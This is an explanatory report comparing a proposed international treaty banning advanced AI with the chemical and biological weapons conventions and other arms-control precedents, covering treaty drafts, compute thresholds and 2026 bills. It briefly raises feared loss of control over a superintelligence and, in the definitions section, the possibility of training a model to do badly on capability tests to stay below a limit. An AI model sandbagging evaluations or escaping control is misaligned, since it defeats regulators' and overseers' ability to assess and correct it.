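# Banning advanced AI by treaty: how feasible it is compared with the chemical and biological weapons bans

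## The two weapons treaties and the proposed bans on advanced AI

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, nearly every state has promised never to develop, make or hold biological or chemical weapons. Some campaigners, researchers and legislators now want a comparable agreement on artificial intelligence. Such an agreement, or AI ban, would forbid anyone to develop AI beyond a stated level, for a time or indefinitely, but could let people keep using existing AI. Its supporters often cite the two conventions as precedents. Governments took almost half a century to get from forbidding biological warfare to forbidding the development of biological weapons, and another two decades to forbid the development of chemical weapons.

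### The Geneva Protocol, the BWC and the CWC

Modern chemical warfare began on 22 April 1915, when German troops released 150 tons of chlorine near Ypres, Belgium. By the end of the First World War, the two sides had used 124,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, which caused about a million casualties, including 90,000 deaths, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018). An 1899 declaration had already outlawed projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. The warring countries argued that it didn't cover their gas shells, because these could also wound people the way ordinary shells did.

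After the First World War, governments had to decide what to forbid. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how Britain put this question in 1920 to the military advisers of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The advisers answered that limits on peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate, René Viviani, argued instead that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder to stop than the manufacture of guns. Many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses.

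The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force since 8 February 1928, forbids the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare", but not their manufacture. As of April 2025 it had 146 parties. Zanders explains that the promise works like a contract. Each party owes it only to the other parties, and only for as long as they keep it themselves. Many governments said so when they joined, and reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, calls the result a no-first-use agreement and notes that it has no means of checking compliance. In the Second World War the Allied and Axis powers made tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons, as the Protocol permitted, that they never fired on the battlefields of Europe.

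The BWC closed this gap for germs and toxins. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents of a kind or in an amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons designed to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine, but only in an amount that the vaccine work justifies.

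The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the treaty but not ratified it, the step that binds a state. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The treaty has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports instead, on such things as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. The arrangement is very cheap. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) puts the likely share of the costs at 11,922 dollars for Israel and 21 dollars for Djibouti if they join.

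A ban on chemical weapons took until the end of the Cold War. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, adopted the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on 3 September 1992, according to *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States began to sign it on 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The CWC forbids the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It also set up the OPCW as a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

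Both conventions also bind each member separately, whereas the Geneva Protocol worked as a contract between its members. The commitment is "never under any circumstances", so an enemy's violation gives a member no right to respond with the same weapon. All the major military powers have accepted these terms. The states that refuse to join do so largely for local reasons. Egypt, for instance, refuses to sign the CWC because Israel has undeclared nuclear weapons.

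The BWC was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and UNODA credits it with a strong norm against using disease as a weapon. But no one is responsible for verifying its results. Under the CWC, inspectors verify that declared weapons are destroyed. On 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, which was also the last declared chemical weapon held by any member. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). An editorial from the US government broadcaster VOA pointed out that no international body had ever before verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The American share of the work alone took more than thirty years. This record covers only the weapons that members declared.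 Syria joined the CWC in 2013, gave up the stocks it had declared, and continued to carry out sarin attacks.

### What a ban on advanced AI would have to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, and most of the proposed bans aim to prevent anyone from building it.

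A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers train it by having computers adjust those numbers repeatedly while processing huge quantities of text and other data, so that the model's output gradually improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of a draft agreement against superintelligence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian organisation that studies how AI might cause human extinction and wants a ban.

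Frontier training needs so much hardware because it takes so many operations. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, one H100 would need about 300 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand of them could in principle do it in twelve days, but in practice would take several times as long, because no chip works at full speed throughout.

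The chips also have to work together. In one common method, each group of chips trains on its own share of the data, and after every step the groups exchange the corrections they have calculated so that they all continue from the same improved model. This exchange requires fast connections between the groups. Running a finished model, called inference, requires far less of this communication. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, bases part of his case for a treaty on this difference, because a rule that slowed the connections might cripple large training runs and still let people use existing models. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, calls this early-stage work and warns that better methods for training across scattered chips could undermine it.

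Hardware on this scale is hard to hide. An H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. The chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Scher cautiously estimates that about three factories in the world make the central component of all these chips. Chemical and biological weapons never had a comparable bottleneck, and most plans for an AI ban rely heavily on this one.

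Controlling hardware would not be enough, however. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations each year. A limit on training compute that works today would allow a more dangerous system later. MIRI therefore wants to restrict some research as well as large training runs. This reopens the question of whether a treaty can restrict research, which the League's officers thought they had settled in 1920.

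Private companies build frontier AI, whereas arms control has usually dealt with state arsenals. In the United States the main companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Because the two countries lead the rest of the world by a substantial margin, MIRI framed its draft as a bargain between them that other states would join afterwards.

### Who wants a ban, and who rejects it

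The main reason for a ban is fear of losing control of AI. Advocates expect that developers using present methods could not make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want, and that people could not stop such a system once it acted against them. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds one. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for this to happen, and Scher compares further development to driving towards a cliff in fog. He therefore concludes that governments should stop AI development soon, well before any agreed danger point.

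Even if superintelligence would be dangerous, states may not hold back from building it. MIRI itself describes the race as a coordination problem in which no country gains from building a machine that harms everyone, but AI brings benefits along the way and each country fears falling behind its rivals. The case for an AI ban also rests on a forecast, whereas the diplomats of 1925 were dealing with a weapon that had already caused a million casualties. A government that finds the forecast unconvincing has little reason to accept the sacrifices a ban requires.

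In 2026 the idea of a ban moved from research groups into legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in the United States and Britain to fears that powerful systems could escape human control. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading American progressives, presented a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, halt development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for some offences. The bill came amid calls for a pause from both industry and government, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was an "existential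 catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September against "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government does not think the bill is the right approach.

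The American bill has poor prospects too. Republicans control Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A rival strategy is to keep American companies ahead of China and solve the safety problems during the lead, but Scher objects that the lead might be only a couple of months. A national ban in the United States or Britain also would not apply to laboratories in China.

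### Bans on use, possession and development

A treaty can forbid states from using, possessing, or developing something. The three weapons treaties differ in which of these they forbid, and an AI ban would differ from all three.

| | Use | Possession | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Forbidden in war between parties | Allowed | Allowed |
| BWC | Forbidden in effect, though Article I does not list use among the banned acts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
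| CWC | Forbidden | Forbidden, with a duty to destroy stocks | Forbidden |
| Proposed AI ban | Existing AI may stay in use | No superintelligence exists to hold | Forbidden beyond a stated level |

Some of the AI proposals, including Sobel's bill, also mention deployment and operation, but those clauses would apply only after somebody had broken the clause on development. The proposals focus on development because their advocates fear a superintelligence that could escape control and act without its owner choosing to use it. Chlorine stays in its cylinder until a soldier releases it, so a promise not to use it has some value, and the threat of retaliation helps to enforce that promise. Building a second superintelligence, however, would not be a sensible way to retaliate against a rival who had built the first.

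A ban on developing advanced AI would be harder to inspect than the ban on chemical weapons. The OPCW could count shells and watch workers destroy them. Inspectors under an AI ban would have to find out who was training what on which chips, and do so before training finished, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other computer file. The limit would also need to be set some way below the level at which systems become dangerous, so it would rule out some that are harmless and commercially valuable. Scher points out that if developers had already trained a dangerous model by the time a treaty came into force, governments would have to set the limit elsewhere and extend the ban to use.

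The effort needed to stop rival states from building such AI can be compared with what the BWC and the CWC required in political, economic and military terms. Politically, the United States and China would have to agree on a limit, bring in other countries and keep the agreement in force through changes of government. Economically, companies and states would give up income and growth, and inspections would cost money. Militarily, each power would give up advantages and might have to threaten or use force against a state that went ahead anyway.

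## What makes a weapons ban succeed or fail

States seldom agree to limit their weapons. They find it hardest during wars and arms races, because rivals distrust each other even though limits would help most then. Scholars have compared the agreements that held with those that failed and listed the conditions that seem to matter. These lists mostly concern weapons, so they fit an AI ban imperfectly, but they show which obstacles governments have overcome before.

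### Desirability and feasibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that arms control has its best chance when both desirability (how much states want a limit) and feasibility (whether they can make it work) are high.

How desirable a ban is depends on the weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness". A weapon can count as horrible because it causes gruesome injuries, kills civilians and soldiers alike, or threatens to upset the political order or start an arms race. Every state would like to keep a useful weapon but deny it to its enemies, so it has to decide which it wants more. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, because states care above all about their own security.

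Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, stay on the right side of it and check on each other, and on how many of them have to take part. "No gas" is a clear line. The old rules for submarines were clear too, but captains couldn't follow them. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, give warning and see the ship's crew to safety, and on the surface even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it. Germany tried to comply early in both world wars and gave up each time.

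Scharre and Lamberth built their scheme on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts names six properties that affect how strongly a weapon resists regulation: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Weapons are harder to regulate if they work well, if armies already rely on them, or if field hospitals know how to treat the wounds they cause. Notoriety, which campaigners can increase, makes regulation easier. Powerful states often try to suppress disruptive weapons, but Watts finds that they rarely succeed. Novelty has made some weapons easier to regulate and others harder.

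Crootof considers only outright bans and lists eight factors that affect whether they succeed. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and less likely if the weapon has proved militarily useful or does something no other weapon can. A narrow, clear ban helps, as does an earlier treaty that already covers the weapon. Public opinion may help, though Crootof calls it "far from decisive". Her last factor is how many states support the ban, and which ones. If most of the world ratifies a treaty but the states that make the weapon do not, she would hesitate to call it a success.

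Whether a ban is legally binding seems to matter much less. Governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, and they usually hold back because they fear an opponent will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same. This fear could support an AI ban only for a limited time. A state that caught its rival training a forbidden system could threaten to resume its own development, but the threat would do little to deter the rival once it had finished training.

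Both papers are about military uses of AI and conclude that banning all of them is unworkable because the technology is so widespread. The current proposals would stop only frontier development, which far fewer states would have to agree to at the outset. An AI ban starts from a weaker position on horribleness, since governments grasped the full horror of poison gas and nuclear weapons only after someone had used them.

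### AI compared with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with the older weapons on eight dimensions. Dasdan uses "AI" to mean systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence. The comparisons are his own qualitative judgements, and he says they are not a measured ranking.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
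|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Convergence of military and economic motives | Mainly military motives, beside a large civil industry | Mainly military motives, beside a civil power sector | Both motives at once |
| Dual use | Limited separability | Limited separability; enrichment partly observable | Inseparable |
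| Verification | Inspected facilities for chemical weapons, no regime for biological ones | Observable materials | Difficult: software hard to observe, large-scale computing partly observable |
| Reputational costs | High (taboo) | Mixed (stigma and prestige) | Low (prestige) |
| Substitutes | Yes, conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Entry barriers | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and deploying |
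| Time scale | Decades to a comprehensive treaty | Decades to a comprehensive treaty | Possibly a shorter period before deployment (conjecture) |

AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Separability is how far a state can give up a banned activity without giving up the civilian industry around it, and Dasdan regards the lack of it as the greatest barrier for AI. A country that gave up chemical weapons could keep its chemical industry, but he expects limits on military AI to restrict economic AI as well, with a large loss of productivity. He also expects that either generals or companies would continue the race if the other agreed to stop.

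AI looks harder to ban on most of the eight rows, but the rows overlap. Strategic value, convergence and dual use all reflect AI's value to both armies and businesses, so counting rows counts that value three times. The time-scale row compares periods that historians can measure with a guess about one that has not ended, as Dasdan acknowledges.

Some entries in the table would also change if it described the proposed bans instead of AI as a whole. An AI ban need not forbid existing models, which could do some of what people want from more advanced ones, so "none" is too strong for substitutes. Barriers to entry are high at the frontier, and Dasdan argues that high barriers made nuclear weapons easier to control by keeping the capability in few hands. There is less reason to weaken the entry on prestige, because a laboratory that builds the world's most capable model boasts about it, while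 no government has boasted of its nerve gas in that way.

The table leaves out the danger that a superintelligence might pose to its owner, although Dasdan discusses it at length elsewhere in the paper. Suppose two rivals can each hold back or press on. Call the payoff for pressing on alone T, for both holding back R, for both pressing on P, and for holding back alone S. If T > R > P > S, the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If R is greater than T, each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, and the diplomats' task is to reassure each side that the other will.

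Dasdan thinks the first ordering is plausible for AI but does not claim to prove it, and he cites other researchers who describe the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust. Which ordering applies depends on what governments believe, because a government has a great deal to gain from building a superintelligence alone if it expects to control it, and almost nothing if it expects to lose control.

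### Do states give up only useless weapons?

A common rule of thumb is that states ban only the weapons they don't need. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law, argues more cautiously that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Lamberth and Scharre likewise find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Frontier AI would be a poor candidate for a ban under this rule, so it is important to look at the exceptions.

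Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least against Christians, but by the end of the twelfth century European armies used it everywhere. The Tokugawa government in Japan had more success with firearms. It made them insignificant for some 250 years, although Japanese armies had carried tens of thousands of them in the 1590s. It moved the gunsmiths to one city, authorised hardly any orders except its own, and from 1609 paid the gunsmiths salaries whether they made guns or not. The policy lasted until 1853, when American warships arrived with guns that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannon fired shot of six to eight pounds. Guns had still been useful, but a single government had ended the wars at home and, for a long time, faced no foreign rival that forced it to rearm. A country that stopped frontier AI on its own today would face such rivals from the start.

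#### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most useful weapons that states have ever tried to limit, and the limits have partly worked. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop their spread, has 190 members, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to cap their own missiles and missile defences. The rules were so complicated that the two countries might not have reached agreement if others had also had to accept them.

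Much of the success in limiting nuclear weapons is due to how few states can build them. A nuclear programme costs billions, takes years, and needs plants and materials that outsiders have some chance of finding. But the limits went no further because the weapons have military value. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty left the major powers with their arsenals, and no nuclear-armed state has signed the newer treaty that would ban the weapons altogether.

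The nuclear precedent supports keeping advanced AI from other countries more than it supports a bargain in which the United States and China both stop, because the leading nuclear powers kept their weapons. Supporters of an AI ban can reply that nobody has a superintelligence yet, so the leaders would only be giving up a technology they don't yet have. This reply has some merit, but a government that is behind may see a freeze as a way to keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused.

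#### Blinding lasers

States sometimes ban a weapon before anyone relies on it. By the early 1990s, it seemed that armies might soon field lasers to blind enemy soldiers permanently. In 1995, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, prohibited lasers "specifically designed" for that purpose. Lamberth and Scharre report that the ban has held. Their other examples of successful advance bans include those on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and military bases in Antarctica.

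The ban on blinding lasers probably succeeded because armies gave up little by accepting it. They may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person temporarily, which have much the same effect on the battlefield. An AI ban would also have the advantage of coming early, but it would require countries to give up more.

The laser ban's wording would be hard to adapt to AI. It defines the banned weapons by their purpose rather than by their power or other technical features. Scharre and Lamberth recommend this approach for new technologies because negotiators are bad at predicting technical details. However, a ban on systems intended to be superintelligent would catch only developers who admitted that intention. Most proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which training is forbidden or needs approval, but technical limits of this kind go out of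 date.

#### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, respectively. All five thought these ships useful, but they wanted to avoid a race that would cost each of them a fortune and leave their relative strength much as it was. The treaty provided for no inspections, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide.

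The five countries that signed the 1922 naval treaty could count each other's ships. Air forces were harder to measure. When delegates at the League of Nations tried to limit them in 1926 and 1927, they argued over whether to measure engine horsepower, lifting capacity or numbers of personnel. According to Ford's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021), each government favoured the measure that hurt its own air force least. They also disagreed about civil aircraft, which an air force could convert to military use. Frontier AI looks more like battleships in this respect, since chips can be counted and training compute can be expressed as a single number. But limits on hardware would not restrict improvements in software. The naval powers had a similar problem when they began to compete in cruisers, a smaller class of ship that the 1922 treaty had not capped.

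Britain and the United States had no quarrel with each other, but they failed to agree on cruisers in 1927, partly because each was thinking of the threat from Japan. They settled the matter in 1930, but Japan had long resented its smaller share and let the limits lapse in 1936, after 14 years. Ford observes that by then the remaining negotiations were among powers that did not much fear one another.

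Japan accepted its place in the naval ranking under the 1922 agreement on large warships, and the agreement ended when Japan was no longer willing to do so. The usefulness of the ships cannot explain both events. China would face a similar choice under any AI ban that preserved an American lead, as would the United States under one that let China catch up.

A naval power also needed years to build a battleship, so the treaty's two-year notice period gave the others time to respond. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. A state that already had the chips and the buildings could move faster.

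#### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone agreements limited commercial products rather than weapons. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to study the damage to the ozone layer but, as Finke notes, imposed no binding cuts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the main chemicals responsible, which were used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans. Chemical companies could also profit from the replacements, and refrigerators still worked with a different coolant.

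Substitutes are the usual explanation for this success, and a fair one, but companies developed some of them because the treaty was coming or already in force. An AI ban might have a similar effect if it pushed investment towards specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery or weather forecasting. The comparison fails for customers who want a more capable general system, because the ban would limit the very property they want, whereas people did not buy spray cans for their effect on ozone.

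Governments also had time to study the ozone problem before they acted. Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI advances quickly and exponentially. He therefore proposes imposing limits first and creating a new organisation that would spend the next five years working out when to relax them.

#### Autonomous weapons

Of all these cases, the talks on autonomous weapons are the closest to an AI ban in both the technology and the governments involved. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and diplomats have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. On 21 November, a conference of the convention's 128 members ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

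*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the conference, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules. Russia reportedly objected to that wording, and by half past three the text required members only to "elaborate" an instrument. They will do so in 2027 and 2028 and then decide whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

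The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to one, and they would probably have won a majority vote. But the voting rule is not the only obstacle. The 98 could write a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of land mines did in 1997, but Russia and the United States could stay out of it, as they did with the land-mine treaty. By Crootof's test, a ban without the main producers is hardly a success.

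A treaty that only willing states join may reduce the harm from land mines, because each country that joins lays fewer of them. It would do much less against superintelligence, because advocates of a ban fear the first one that anybody builds. A hundred supportive governments could press the United States and China to join, but their support could not substitute for the participation of those two countries.

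The talks on autonomous weapons may make an AI ban look harder than it is. If Russia and the United States accepted limits on these weapons, they would give up an advantage largely to protect other countries' soldiers and civilians. If advocates of an AI ban are right about the dangers of superintelligence, a government that stopped building it would also be protecting itself. American opposition to rules on autonomous weapons therefore doesn't settle how the United States would respond to an AI ban if it came to fear superintelligence too, but it does show that support from most other countries will not be enough.

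### How far the cases can be trusted

Each of these outcomes has a plausible explanation, but readers should be suspicious of these explanations because, with so many possible factors and so few cases, at least one factor will nearly always fit. Watts lists six factors, and Crootof and Dasdan list eight each, while the major attempts to limit modern weapons are few and differ from each other in many ways. Morrow's sample of 48 wars is larger, but he studied how armies behaved in wartime, whereas an AI ban would restrict research and industry in peacetime.

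The factors also tend to move together. If a weapon offers little advantage, few states will cheat, so weak inspections may be enough. Campaigners will also find it easier to build a stigma, a widely shared view that having or using the weapon is disgraceful in itself. Scharre and Lamberth write that a weapon may become stigmatised because it offers no decisive advantage. A historian who finds low value, strong stigma and good compliance in the same case can't tell which of them made the ban succeed.

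Judgements of military value are also often made in hindsight. Before the First World War nobody knew how much gas would achieve, and once states have given up a weapon, it is easy to say they never needed it. Expanding bullets show that such claims can be misleading. An international declaration banned them from war in 1899 and armies have mostly complied, but police forces prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander.

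Whether a ban counts as a success depends partly on when it is judged. The naval limits seemed sound in 1930 but had lapsed by the end of 1936. The American-Soviet treaty that limited missile defences lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the one that banned intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1987 until 2019. A treaty can also get credit for restraint that states would have shown anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs without any formal agreement. If they had signed one, historians might now count it as a success.

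These weaknesses limit the case against an AI ban as much as the case for it. A few dozen agreements on warships, missiles, gas and mines cannot be used to estimate the odds of banning a technology that governments would have to stop before it existed. In nearly all of those agreements, the main danger came from an enemy who had the weapon and chose to use it. None tested how states behave when they believe a weapon might destroy whoever builds it.

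## Defining what is forbidden

A ban needs a definition that companies, courts and inspectors can apply. The chemical and biological weapons conventions define weapons mainly by purpose, because most of the materials also have peaceful uses. This works poorly for AI, since people with peaceful aims could cause the accident that advocates of a ban fear. Their proposals therefore base the definition on what an AI system can do, how much computing its training takes or the subject of the research, and most combine these approaches.

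### How the CWC and the BWC define a weapon

Article II of the CWC treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks can therefore keep tons of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but even one cylinder is a chemical weapon if an army intends to use the gas against people.

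The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They mainly determine which chemicals members must declare and which plants inspectors may visit. They do not cover every chemical the treaty bans as a weapon, and chlorine, for example, is on none of them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses outside weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use in large quantities to make plastics.

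Because the ban doesn't depend on the schedules, nobody can escape it by inventing a new poison. The nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was already a chemical weapon under the CWC, even though members did not add its group, the Novichoks, to Schedule 1 until 2019.

The BWC doesn't list the agents it bans. It covers biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The 1972 wording therefore still covers organisms engineered since, and it has let vaccine makers continue their work. The drawback is that somebody has to judge what a government intends. A laboratory has to grow anthrax whether it is testing a vaccine or preparing an attack. Outsiders have to infer the purpose from the amounts, the equipment and the government's explanation, and the treaty sets no quantity limit to help them.

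A purpose test would be worse suited to AI. Companies usually train frontier models to sell useful products, so the test would exempt most of the work an AI ban is supposed to stop. It would catch only laboratories that admitted to seeking superintelligence, although many openly aim to surpass people at every cognitive task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

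*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* keeps the idea of purpose but removes the need to prove it. Under this illustrative treaty, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The annotations contrast this with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which does not try to stop people from making such a weapon by accident.

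### Banning superintelligence by name

The obvious way to ban superintelligence is to define it and forbid it. Four texts do this differently. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is one of the first full treaty drafts. MIRI's 2025 draft has two closely related versions, the agreement by Scher and colleagues and the annotated treaty. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise the main terms of their 2026 US bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill that Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

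| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Limits on training compute | Other limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft, 2023 | AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains; human-level AI is forbidden too | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ | None specific to research |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² | Ban on research that leads towards superintelligence |
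| American bill, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | No figure in the sponsors' summary | Pause on the most advanced AI until a new agency has set rules |
| British bill, 2026 | AI that could defeat the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | No figure; ministers must monitor compute | Ban on automating AI research; limits on improving four dangerous skills |

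Small differences in wording could decide whether the American bill bans a future technology or a current product. The sponsors' summary says the bill covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and a press release from Sanders refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

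Sanders announced the bill on 3 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly the human level. If Brockman is right and the law uses the word "match", Astra may already be illegal, and the new agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. If the law uses "exceed", the dispute would be over what counts as "a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the summary doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range.

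A graded scale might help. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said that the best definition of superintelligence came from a Google DeepMind paper, which ranks AI on five levels, from the ability of an unskilled person to superhuman. A treaty could then specify a forbidden level, but the parties would still have to agree on the tests, and a company could train its model to do badly on them to stay below that level.

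Definitions based on danger avoid the comparison with human abilities but are even harder to test. Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so a court would have to rely on experts' predictions. The developer might also not learn that a system met the definition until after training it. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping development before that point because controls on running a finished model would require much more intrusive checks.

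The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, tries to solve the problem by also covering the steps that lead to superintelligence, which it calls precursors. They include computing resources, which suppliers would have to report on, and four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against a "material" improvement in any of the four, meaning one that an expert would consider meaningful. Ministers would write the precautions and have to review the reasoning behind them at least every six months.

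The bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. A developer could not defend the work by saying that it was meant to benefit people or was a by-product of other research. This reverses the rule in the CWC, where a peaceful purpose makes a toxic chemical lawful. The court would also presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills.

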